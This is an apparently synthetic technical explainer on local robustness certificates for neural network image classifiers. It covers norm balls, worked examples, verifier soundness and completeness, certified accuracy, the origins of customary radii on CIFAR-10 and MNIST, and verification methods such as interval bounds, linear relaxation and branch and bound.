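# What a local robustness certificate establishes about a neural network

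## What a local robustness certificate says

A local robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier, usually a neural network, gives the same answer for every input in a stated set around one given input. Suppose the input is a photograph of a road sign and the set contains every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most 1% of the brightness range. The certificate covers all of those images, including the ones nobody has tested, but no images outside the set.

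The demand for such proofs goes back to 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, used gradients to alter inputs so that they evaded several widely used kinds of classifier. Most of the defences that followed with only experimental support failed against stronger attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, cited those failures as a reason to want proofs, since one failed attack on a model doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

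### Classifiers, distances and balls

A classifier of this kind takes a list of numbers x (three per pixel for a colour image) and returns one score for each class. Its answer, f(x), is the class with the highest score. The margin is that class's score minus the highest other score. When x changes, the answer stays the same as long as the original class still scores higher than every other class.

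The distance from an input x to a changed input x′ is computed from the list of differences δ = x′ − x. L1 is the sum of their absolute values. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of their squares. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest absolute difference, and L0 is the number of nonzero differences. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), these are 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 2. The first three are mathematical norms. L0 is not, because doubling δ does not double the count, but people use it in the same way.

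A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance, the radius, of a centre. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc, the L∞ ball is a square and the L1 ball is a diamond. The L0 ball of radius 1 is a cross made of the horizontal and vertical lines through the centre, which extend forever unless the inputs are otherwise bounded.

The claim that a certificate proves is then:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

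*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines local robustness this way. A single x′ in the ball with a different answer is a counterexample and refutes the claim that the network is locally robust. Because the claim covers every point in the ball, someone could draw a million random points from it, see the same answer every time, and still not know whether the claim is true.

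The word "local" also matters, because no classifier on continuous inputs satisfies the formula at every x, for any positive ε, unless it gives the same answer everywhere. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. If two inputs get different answers, then any path from one to the other in steps shorter than ε must include two consecutive points with different answers, and the formula fails at both.

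### A linear classifier by hand

Take a classifier with two inputs and a single score, s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6, which answers "positive" when the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. (One score is enough for two classes. Give the negative class a constant score of 0, and s is the margin whenever the answer is positive.) At x = (1, 1) the score is 3 + 4 − 6 = 1, so the answer is positive. A change δ moves the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and an attacker who wants the other answer has to bring it down by 1. The cheapest way to do that depends on how one measures the change:

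| Measure | Cheapest change | Fall in score per unit of change | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 5 | 1/5 |
| L∞ | (−1/7, −1/7) | 7 | 1/7 |
| L1 | (0, −1/4) | 4 | 1/4 |

Under L2, the attacker takes the shortest path to the boundary by moving opposite to the weights (3, 4), and the score falls by 5 per unit, the length of the weight vector. Under L∞, only the largest change counts, so the attacker moves both inputs by the full amount and the score falls by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit. Under L1, the sizes of the two changes are added together, so the attacker should change only the input with the larger weight. Under L0, changing one entry is enough to change the classification (set x₂ to 0.7), so the only L0 claim that holds here is the trivial one about the centre itself.

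The numbers 5, 7 and 4 are all norms of the weight vector w. The L2 distance uses the L2 norm of the weights, the L∞ distance uses their L1 norm, and the L1 distance uses their L∞ norm. In each case, the norm of the weights is the dual of the norm that measures the distance, because the dual norm is the most score that a change of size 1 can remove. Hölder's inequality gives the general bound |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

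The inequality alone gives only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, equal to the score divided by the dual norm. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) give, for each p from 1 to infinity, a change of exactly that size that reaches the boundary. The distance for a linear classifier with weights w and offset b is therefore exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. Real networks show a somewhat similar pattern. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) estimated the smallest class-changing perturbations for an image network, VGG-19, and found them concentrated on a few pixels for p near 1 and spread over all the pixels for large p.

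In the example, the score can be 0 at a distance of exactly 1/5, and the classifier outputs "negative" for a score of 0. The formula uses "≤ ε", so it holds for every ε below 1/5 but fails at 1/5. Cohen and colleagues use a strict "<" in their own guarantee, which excludes the edge of the ball. Comparing the three radii doesn't show which guarantee is strongest, because none of the three regions contains either of the others. For instance, the L∞ radius is the smallest, but the corners of its square lie about 0.202 from the centre in straight-line distance, just outside the disc of radius 0.2.

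### Sound and complete verifiers

A deep network has no such formula, so a program called a verifier must search for a proof. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three results a verifier can return: a proof of robustness, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true claim and finds a counterexample to every false one. Only a sound verifier's output counts as a certificate. Completeness makes a verifier useful more often, but it requires a lot of computation. Complete verification of networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero) is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that, despite much progress, hard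 instances often still can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. Even a complete verifier, run with a time limit, will therefore sometimes return no answer.

The linear example shows how a sound method can miss a true claim. A common test, which *TorchLean* (2026) states as a theorem, computes a lower limit on the winning class's score over the whole ball and an upper limit on every other score. If the lower limit is above all the upper ones, the answer cannot change. The classifier gives the same answers as before if it uses two scores, A = 4x₁ + 4x₂ for positive and B = x₁ + 6 for negative, because A − B is still 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6. Over an L∞ ball of radius ε around (1, 1), A can fall to 8 − 8ε and B can rise to 7 + ε, so the test succeeds only for ε below 1/9.

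The true limit is 1/7, so the claim holds at ε = 1/8, but the test fails to prove it. The test compares the lowest value of A with the highest value of B, and no single input produces both, because A is lowest when x₁ is small and B is highest when x₁ is large. Bounding the difference A − B directly gives the true limit. An inconclusive result from an incomplete verifier is therefore weak evidence that a network is vulnerable, and the networks it fails to certify are often robust.

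### A radius fixed in advance and a radius computed

One can fix ε, perhaps because a specification requires it, and ask whether the claim holds at this input for that ε, or one can look for the largest r for which the method can prove the claim at this input. Both tasks produce a proof of the same formula. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call the first task verification and the second certification, though they note that usage varies between communities.

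A complete verifier for fixed radii can also approximate the largest certifiable radius by repeatedly halving the search range. In the linear example under L∞, starting from the range 0 to 1/2, it would find a counterexample at 1/4, a proof at 1/8, counterexamples at 3/16 and 5/32, and a proof at 9/64. After these five runs, the limit is known to lie between 0.1406 and 0.1563 (the true value is about 0.1429).

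With an incomplete method, the computed r is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the network's answer. A network with a certified radius of 0.1 at some input may therefore be as robust there as one with a radius of 0.2, or more robust, if the method gives a tighter bound for the second network. A pass at a fixed ε is even less informative, since the nearest input that changes the answer may be just beyond ε or much farther away.

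### Stable answers can be wrong

The formula does not use the right answer. If the input (1, 1) in the example really belongs to the negative class, the classifier is wrong there, and the same proof shows that it stays wrong at every point within 1/5. Brau and colleagues describe such a model as "confidently wrong" throughout a neighbourhood. They add that certifying correctness would require the true answer to be available when the model runs.

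Published definitions differ on whether robustness includes correctness. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) calls a model robust on a set if it gives the same answer throughout, and robustly correct if that answer is the true label. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* defines local robustness using the input's label y₀ instead of the network's prediction f(x), so a misclassified input fails the definition. *TorchLean* has a similar-looking condition, but its y is the network's prediction at the centre. Anyone comparing two certificates therefore has to check whether the label is the input's given label or the network's prediction.

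A model can be correct at the centre of a certified ball and still be wrong elsewhere in it. If the ball is so large that the true class changes inside it, the certificate guarantees a mistake at some inputs, because the model gives the same answer throughout the ball. Mangal and colleagues' theorem about accuracy under attack rules this out by assuming that the true label is constant within ε of every input the model will receive, and that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart.

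### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy, the usual summary of many certificates, also accounts for whether the predictions are correct. For a test set of n inputs xᵢ with known labels yᵢ and a fixed radius ε, it is the share of inputs for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and the verifier certifies f at xᵢ with radius ε. It is also called verified robust accuracy or certified robust accuracy.

Both conditions are necessary. A program that answers "cat" to everything is certified robust at every input and radius, but its certified accuracy is 10% on a test set where one picture in ten shows a cat.

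If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly. The share it still classifies correctly under the best available attack is an upper bound, which can only fall as attacks improve. The difference between the two bounds is the share of inputs whose robustness is unknown.

In a typical result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers labels 67% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. It mislabels or declines to label the other 33%. A further 18% are labeled correctly but lack a certificate at that radius, though some of them may well be robust. The classifiers work by adding random noise, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, at most 0.1% in these experiments. Across the 500 images tested,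 the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, which is why Cohen and colleagues call their figure "approximate".

### Training, evaluation and live use

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three stages of a model's life at which people use the word "certified". One is certified training, which optimises the network to be easy to certify, typically by including a sound bound in the quantity that training minimises. This makes a later proof more likely to succeed but does not itself produce a certificate. Some of these training methods use only heuristics and involve no proof.

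After training, a developer can run a verifier over a labelled test set and report certified accuracy. Speed matters less at this stage, but still matters. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which leading tools could take up to five minutes per input to finish on as many as 80% of the inputs for a small image network. They conclude that certification is mainly useful for networks whose training prepared them for it. That is sensible advice for someone who controls the training, but it offers little help to an assessor who has to judge a finished model as it stands.

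In the last stage, live use, the system computes a certificate for each input as it arrives. If no certificate is available, the system can reject the input or pass it to a person. The input has no label yet, so a certificate can establish only that the prediction is stable. The certificate is also centred on the input as received, which an attacker may already have altered.

### The parts of a complete claim

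A certificate that someone else can check has to fix seven things. The right-hand column fills them in for the linear example.

| Part | What it settles | Linear example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which function the proof is about | Positive if 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 is above 0, otherwise negative |
| Centre | The input around which the claim holds | (1, 1) |
| Perturbation set | Which kinds of change the proof covers | An L2 ball |
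| Radius | How large the changes may be, and in what units | Any ε below 1/5, in the units of the inputs |
| Output property | What stays the same | The answer "positive" |
| Arithmetic | Whether the proof concerns exact numbers or a computer's rounded ones | Exact fractions |
| Confidence | Whether the proof is certain or can fail with a stated probability | Certain |

Published claims often omit some of these details. For example, "certified at radius 0.5" omits both the norm and the scale of the inputs. Cohen and colleagues write their 0.5 as 127/255, which shows that pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 0.5 would not allow even one pixel to change by a single step.

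## Choosing the norm and the radius

Like Cohen and colleagues' 127/255, published radii for images usually assume pixel values that run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. (Some systems rescale the values again before the network, and a radius in those units means something different.)

### What each norm permits

An L∞ radius of 8/255 allows every colour value in the image to change by up to 8 steps, in any pattern. The ball includes an even brightening of 3% and faint static over the whole picture, but excludes any image in which even one value changes by 9 steps.

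An L2 radius limits the total change, which an attacker may spread out or concentrate. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Under an L2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can change only one number by 127 steps, or all of them by about 2.3 steps. Turning a single black pixel white takes an L2 distance of √3, about 1.73, so even a radius of 1.0 does not cover it.

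### Where the customary radii came from

Five radii recur in work on CIFAR-10: 2/255 and 8/255 for L∞, and 36/255, 0.5 and 1.0 for L2.

An early and much-copied use of 8/255 comes from research on attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on attacked images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They let the attacks change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full range on CIFAR-10, and by up to 0.3 of it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They said they wanted to capture "perceptual similarity", but they did not measure it, and they left better notions of similarity to future research. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then fixed the radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of accuracy under attack.

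Certification work uses an L∞ radius of 2/255 more often than 8/255. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) trained one residual network for each radius. Certified accuracy was 53.9% at 2/255 and 21.8% at 8/255, and the 8/255 network classified only 28.7% of unaltered test images correctly. They describe 8/255 as the amount typically considered in experimental work. Certifiers probably favored 2/255 because they could prove something useful at that radius.

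Wong and colleagues also give a derivation for 36/255, and it seems to contain a slip. They wanted an L2 ball with about the same volume as the L∞ ball of radius 2/255, and used the conversion

ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞,

where d is the number of inputs. For MNIST, d = 784 and ε∞ = 0.1 give their L2 radius of 1.58. For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 gives 63/255. Their figure of 36/255 follows from d = 1,024, the number of pixels, so they seem to have left out the three colour values. The formula also overestimates slightly, as they acknowledge, and exactly equal volumes would need an L2 radius of about 54/255.

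The two balls would differ even if they had equal volume. A random point in the L∞ ball of radius 2/255 lies at an L2 distance of about 64/255 from the centre, so almost all of that ball is outside an L2 ball of radius 36/255 or 54/255.

The other two L2 radii are round numbers. RobustBench uses 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and takes its thresholds from earlier papers, "chosen such that the true label should stay the same". *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which tests a defence against attacks but does not certify it, uses 1 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. There is therefore no single L2 convention, even for one dataset.

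### How one ball fits inside another

A certificate in one norm always implies one in any other, though often a weak one. In d dimensions, the corners of an L∞ ball of radius a are its farthest points from the centre in straight-line (L2) distance. At a corner, all d values have changed by a, so the distance is √(d·a²) = a√d. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore covers the whole L∞ ball exactly when a ≤ r/√d.

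In the other direction, an L2 ball of radius r contains points where one value has moved by the full r, so it fits inside an L∞ ball only if that ball's radius is at least r.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4. An ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224 has d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388.

| Certified ball | Images | Largest ball of the other norm inside it | Smallest ball of the other norm around it |
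|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 36/255 | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.65/255 | L∞, 36/255 |
| L2, 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2.3/255 | L∞, 127.5/255 |
| L2, 1.0 | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4.6/255 | L∞, 255/255 |
| L2, 1.0 | ImageNet | L∞, 0.66/255 | L∞, 255/255 |
| L∞, 2/255 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.008 | L2, 0.43 |
| L∞, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.031 | L2, 1.74 |
| L∞, 4/255 | ImageNet | L2, 0.016 | L2, 6.09 |

An L2 certificate at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 implies the L∞ certificate at 2/255 but is far too small to imply the one at 8/255. On ImageNet, an L2 radius of 1.0 is too small to let every value change by one step (1/255). The same L2 radius allows one-seventh as much change per value on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet images are seven times as wide and as high.

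Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule. A certificate of radius r_p in the norm L_p covers every change whose L_q size is at most

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r_p,

with 1/∞ read as 0. When q is larger than p, the limiting case is a change spread evenly over all d values, which gives the power of d. When q is smaller than p, the limiting case is a change to a single value, which has the same size in every norm, so the radius carries over unchanged. Beyond the limit an attack may exist, but need not.

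### Grounds for a radius

Researchers usually justify a radius on the ground that people can't see changes that small. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some attacked images begin to look like another class (one frog partly resembles a deer), and at 32/255 many have changed class. The paper supports these thresholds with sample pictures rather than a count of viewers' answers. It also links whether an attack within a given radius can change an image's class to the image's contrast, so a radius that is safe for one photograph may be too large for another.

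Norms are a poor guide to what people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, while random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. They call a distance "aligned" if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of a different class. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a distance could label each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Whether people can see a perturbation also matters less in a system where nobody looks at the inputs.

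If the concern is ordinary disturbance, the measured noise of the actual camera would be a better basis for the radius, which should be large enough to contain nearly all of that noise. The published reasons for the customary radii do not include such a measurement, and some of those radii could be too small. For example, if the noise in each value is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one step (1/255), its L2 size on a CIFAR-10 image is about 55/255, or 0.22, which is more than 36/255 but less than 0.5. On an ImageNet image it is about 1.52, well outside a ball of radius 1.0. The largest change to any single value in an ImageNet image is usually between 4 and 5 steps, so an L∞ radius of 4/255 would also be too small.

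Using the same radius as earlier papers helps a researcher find out whether a new method beats an old one, but it gives an assessor no reason to think the radius suits a particular system. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2, quoted alone, might contain all the other samples in a dataset or none of them.

The most direct evidence of whether a radius is too large is how people label the attacked images. If they label an image differently after the attack, the radius was too large for that image. Brau and colleagues report that the best network in *Adversarial robustness limits via scaling-law and human-alignment studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and that the paper's extrapolation levels off near 90%, at roughly a billion times the training computation. One would expect a ceiling below 100% if some attacked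 images no longer showed their original class, but the ceiling could have other causes, and only people's labels can distinguish between them.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer while people see the same thing. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input within ε of the original that people assign to a different class, although the model's answer stays the same. If a certificate's ball is so large that it includes inputs from another class, the certificate guarantees that the model gets those inputs wrong.

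Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change every value by more than half the range, a radius above 0.5, can turn any image into uniform grey. The same grey image then lies in every ball, so the network must give every certified image the same answer. They mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 after testing only a weak attack. No classifier can achieve that accuracy against every allowed change.

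Smaller radii can fail too. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5. The classifier is very robust under L∞ because most MNIST pixels are far from the threshold. But an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1 when thresholding removes its fainter strokes.

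Tramèr and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested how often this happens on MNIST. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at large radii. Their program took a test digit, searched the digits of other classes for the closest one (after small rotations and shifts), and altered the original to resemble it more closely, within the allowed distance. They made 100 such images for each norm. One researcher also edited 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a label other than the original.

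Viewers agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. For L∞ changes of 0.3, the success rate was 21% for the program and 26% for the hand-made images. At 0.4, the rates rose to 37% and 88%. Under L0, the program changed the label of 55% of the images, altering about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The automated figures may be a little high. An earlier version of the same study, by Jacobsen and colleagues, reports only 14 successes out of 100 at an L∞ radius of 0.3 under the 70% rule, although its introduction also gives 21%. By either figure, a radius of 0.3 is too large for many digits.

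Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an L∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that radius, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. It agreed with the human viewers on only 63% of them (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, agreement with the viewers fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the network classifies 87% of digits correctly under attack, because the attack can change the correct label.

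A network could pass the certification and still fail in this way because MNIST digits are so uniform. They are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than one half. This count is presumably little help in telling whether an arbitrary drawing is an 8, but within MNIST it predicts the class fairly well and is robust to pixel changes of 0.4. Training for robustness encourages networks to rely on such features. An undefended network agreed with the viewers on 33% of the 21 automated images that had changed class at 0.3, while a network trained against L∞ attacks of that size agreed on none. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared across the paper's other robust models.

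They argue on theoretical grounds that no radius avoids both kinds of error. For a given image, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would put in another class. Because the norm doesn't match human judgement, at least some inputs have images farther away than ε* that still show the original class. A radius below ε* excludes those images, so the model may misclassify them. A radius above ε* includes the nearest image from another class, and a certificate then guarantees that the model misclassifies it.

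An MNIST radius of 0.3 is about 77/255, far larger than the customary 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so these results do not show that 8/255 is too large. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues, who reliably fooled human labellers with L∞ changes of 25/255.

### Half the distance between classes

A natural choice is to keep the radius below half the smallest distance between differently labelled images. The balls around any two such images then don't overlap, so a classifier can be constant on each ball and correct at both centres.

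*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures these distances under L∞. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels is 0.212 apart, and no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. Half of 0.212 is 27/255, more than three times the customary 8/255. Across the four datasets studied, only a handful of very noisy images were closer to another class than twice the usual attack radius. Wong and colleagues made a similar check under L2. MNIST digits are at least 3.24 apart, and the radius they chose, 1.58, is just under half of that.

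These measurements show that accuracy and robustness are compatible on the images in the dataset. They don't cover the images in between, and the nearest image of another class is usually one that nobody has collected. For MNIST, *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) gives 0.737 as the smallest L∞ distance between classes, which would permit a radius of 0.37, yet people gave a different label to about a fifth of the digits attacked at a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, human labellers were fooled at 25/255, which is also below the permitted 27/255. Class separation in a dataset therefore supports the assumption about distances in Mangal and colleagues' theorem, but not its other assumption, about constant true labels.

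The measured distance also depends on the number of images, since adding more can only reduce the minimum. It is not much help in choosing a training radius either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a training radius less than a fifth of the value suggested by this distance, and on a two-dimensional dataset with about twice the suggested value.

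Half the class separation is therefore a useful upper limit on the radius. Above it, the balls around the closest pair of images from different classes overlap, so no classifier can have correct certificates for both. A radius below this limit still needs to be checked with human viewers.

### Writing down the reason

Someone who has to defend a radius later can record the choice in six steps.

1. Describe the changes that the certificate should cover, and what would cause them, before choosing a norm. Small changes everywhere suggest L∞, and a limited total that may be concentrated suggests L2. Whether real attackers keep to either limit is a separate question.
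2. State the norm, the radius, the range of the input values and the number of inputs. For an L2 radius, also give r/√d in steps per value, which is often surprisingly small.
3. Name the ground for the number and attach the evidence, such as a noise measurement from the actual sensor. If the only ground is comparison with earlier papers, write that.
4. Measure the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs in the system's own data, using the same norm. If the radius is more than half of it, inspect the closest pairs for wrong labels and, if the labels are right, reduce the radius.
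5. Ask someone to change the class of a random sample of inputs by hand without leaving the ball, and show the results to other people, mixed with unaltered inputs. Include low-contrast images. Report how many labels changed, and reduce the radius if the number is too high for the use in question.
6. Fix the radius before running the verifier. Otherwise it is tempting to settle on whichever radius gives a respectable certified accuracy.

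For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the record might read: "The L2 radius is 0.5, for 3,072 input values between 0 and 1. A change of this size, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 2.3 steps of 1/255. We chose the radius to match RobustBench and made no sensor measurement. Viewers relabelled none of the 50 images we edited by hand."

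## Proving that no input in the ball changes the output

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds at every point of the ball. A bound above zero proves the robustness claim. The methods below differ in how close the bound comes to the true minimum margin and how long it takes to compute. All of them are deterministic, so a proof from a sound verifier is certain unless rounding errors invalidate it.

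A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to check each method by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), m = h₂ − h₁ − 0.4.

One class has the score h₂, the other has the score h₁ + 0.4, and the margin m is the first score minus the second. At the input (1.0, 0.5), h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 1.5, so m = 0.6. The claim is that m stays above zero for every input within an L∞ distance ε of this one. This is true for every ε below 0.3 but false at 0.3, because lowering x₂ to 0.2 brings m to zero.

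### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range. For ε = 0.2, it goes as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ highest, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. By the same reasoning, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.1 and 1.9.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
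4. The margin is at least 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.2.

The lower bound is negative, so the method returns "unknown". Step 4 has the same flaw as the two-score test for the linear classifier. It combines the lowest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.8, with the highest h₁, which needs x₁ = 1.2, and no single input can have both values. For a general ε, the lower bound is 0.6 − 4ε, so interval bounds certify only radii below 0.15, which is half the true limit.

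The method takes very little computation. For a layer with weights W, the centre of the new range is the layer's ordinary output at the old centre, and the new half-width is |W| times the old one. But in a deep network, the method repeats the mistake of step 4 at every layer, and the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

### Linear relaxation

A verifier loses less if it keeps formulas in place of ranges. At ε = 0.2, both ReLUs receive only positive numbers and pass them on unchanged, so

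m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 = 2x₂ − 0.4.

The x₁ terms cancel. Since x₂ is at least 0.3, m is at least 0.2, which proves the claim.

Above ε = 0.25, x₁ − x₂ is negative in part of the ball, and the first ReLU is zero there. Such a unit is called unstable, and no single linear formula describes it. Linear relaxation encloses it between two straight lines. If its input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, then

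αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

For ε = 0.28, z ranges from −0.06 to 1.06, and the upper line gives h₁ ≤ 0.946z + 0.057. Substituting this into the margin gives m ≥ 0.054x₁ + 1.946x₂ − 0.457. The lowest value of this bound in the ball is 0.01, which is positive, so the claim is proved again. At ε = 0.29, the same calculation gives −0.02, so the proof fails even though the true minimum margin is +0.02. The method works for this input up to about ε = 0.283.

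The lower line isn't used here because h₁ enters the margin with a minus sign. In larger networks, both the lower line and the choice of α affect the bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

### Branch and bound

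When the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. For ε = 0.29, it splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.02.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.52.

Both bounds are positive, so the claim holds. Each split removes the error from one unstable unit. Once no unstable units remain, the network is linear in every case and an exact minimum is easy to find, so the method is complete. But the number of cases can double with every unstable unit. Thirty such units can produce more than a billion cases, though good bounds usually settle many of them together.

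A verifier can also split the inputs. At ε = 0.2, cutting the range of x₁ into four strips of width 0.1 is enough for plain interval bounds to give m ≥ 0.1 on each strip. This works well with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, another tool in the competition, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks.

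### SMT and mixed-integer solvers

One can also give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logic with arithmetic. The solver searches the ball for a counterexample, an input with m ≤ 0. Each ReLU becomes a choice between "z ≥ 0 and h = z" and "z ≤ 0 and h = 0". The solver makes some choices and checks whether the remaining constraints can all hold. If they contradict each other, it records the choices that caused the contradiction and never tries that combination again. If it rules out every combination, no counterexample exists, which proves the claim. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition's main track, uses this design.

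Mixed-integer programming uses a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, for each unstable ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver then minimises m and, for ε = 0.29, finds the true minimum, 0.02. Much like branch and bound, it typically starts by letting a take fractional values, which turns the constraints back into the linear relaxation and gives −0.02, and then branches on a. Specialised verifiers are faster mainly because they compute bounds for many cases at once on graphics processors.

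Because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, any of these methods can run out of time. A verifier can share some of the work between inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) groups images that activate similar sets of ReLUs, analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, and verifies the group jointly from there. If the joint proof fails, the verifier removes one suspect image and continues with the others. This was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

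### Proved, counterexample, unknown

The table gives each method's lower bound on m in the example, and the outcome.

| Radius | True minimum | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20, proved | 0.40, proved | Proved |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20, unknown | 0.20, proved | Proved |
| 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.56, unknown | −0.02, unknown | Proved |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.80, unknown | −0.20, unknown | Counterexample |

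Interval bounds return "unknown" at 0.20, where the claim is true, and at 0.35, where it is false. A negative lower bound is not the margin of any actual input, so it does not show that some input in the ball changes the output. Showing that requires a counterexample, such as (1.0, 0.15), where m = −0.1. Because one counterexample disproves the claim, many verifiers run an ordinary attack before they attempt a proof.

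The competition shows how often a verifier returns "unknown" on a robust input. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack and then linear relaxation, without splitting. On 200 tasks with networks for CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), it found 33 counterexamples, proved no inputs robust and left 167 tasks open. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 127 of those 167 and found no further counterexamples, so at least three-quarters of SuperSimple's "unknown" results were on robust inputs. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that a basic linear relaxation could prove robust, which partly explains why SuperSimple proved none.

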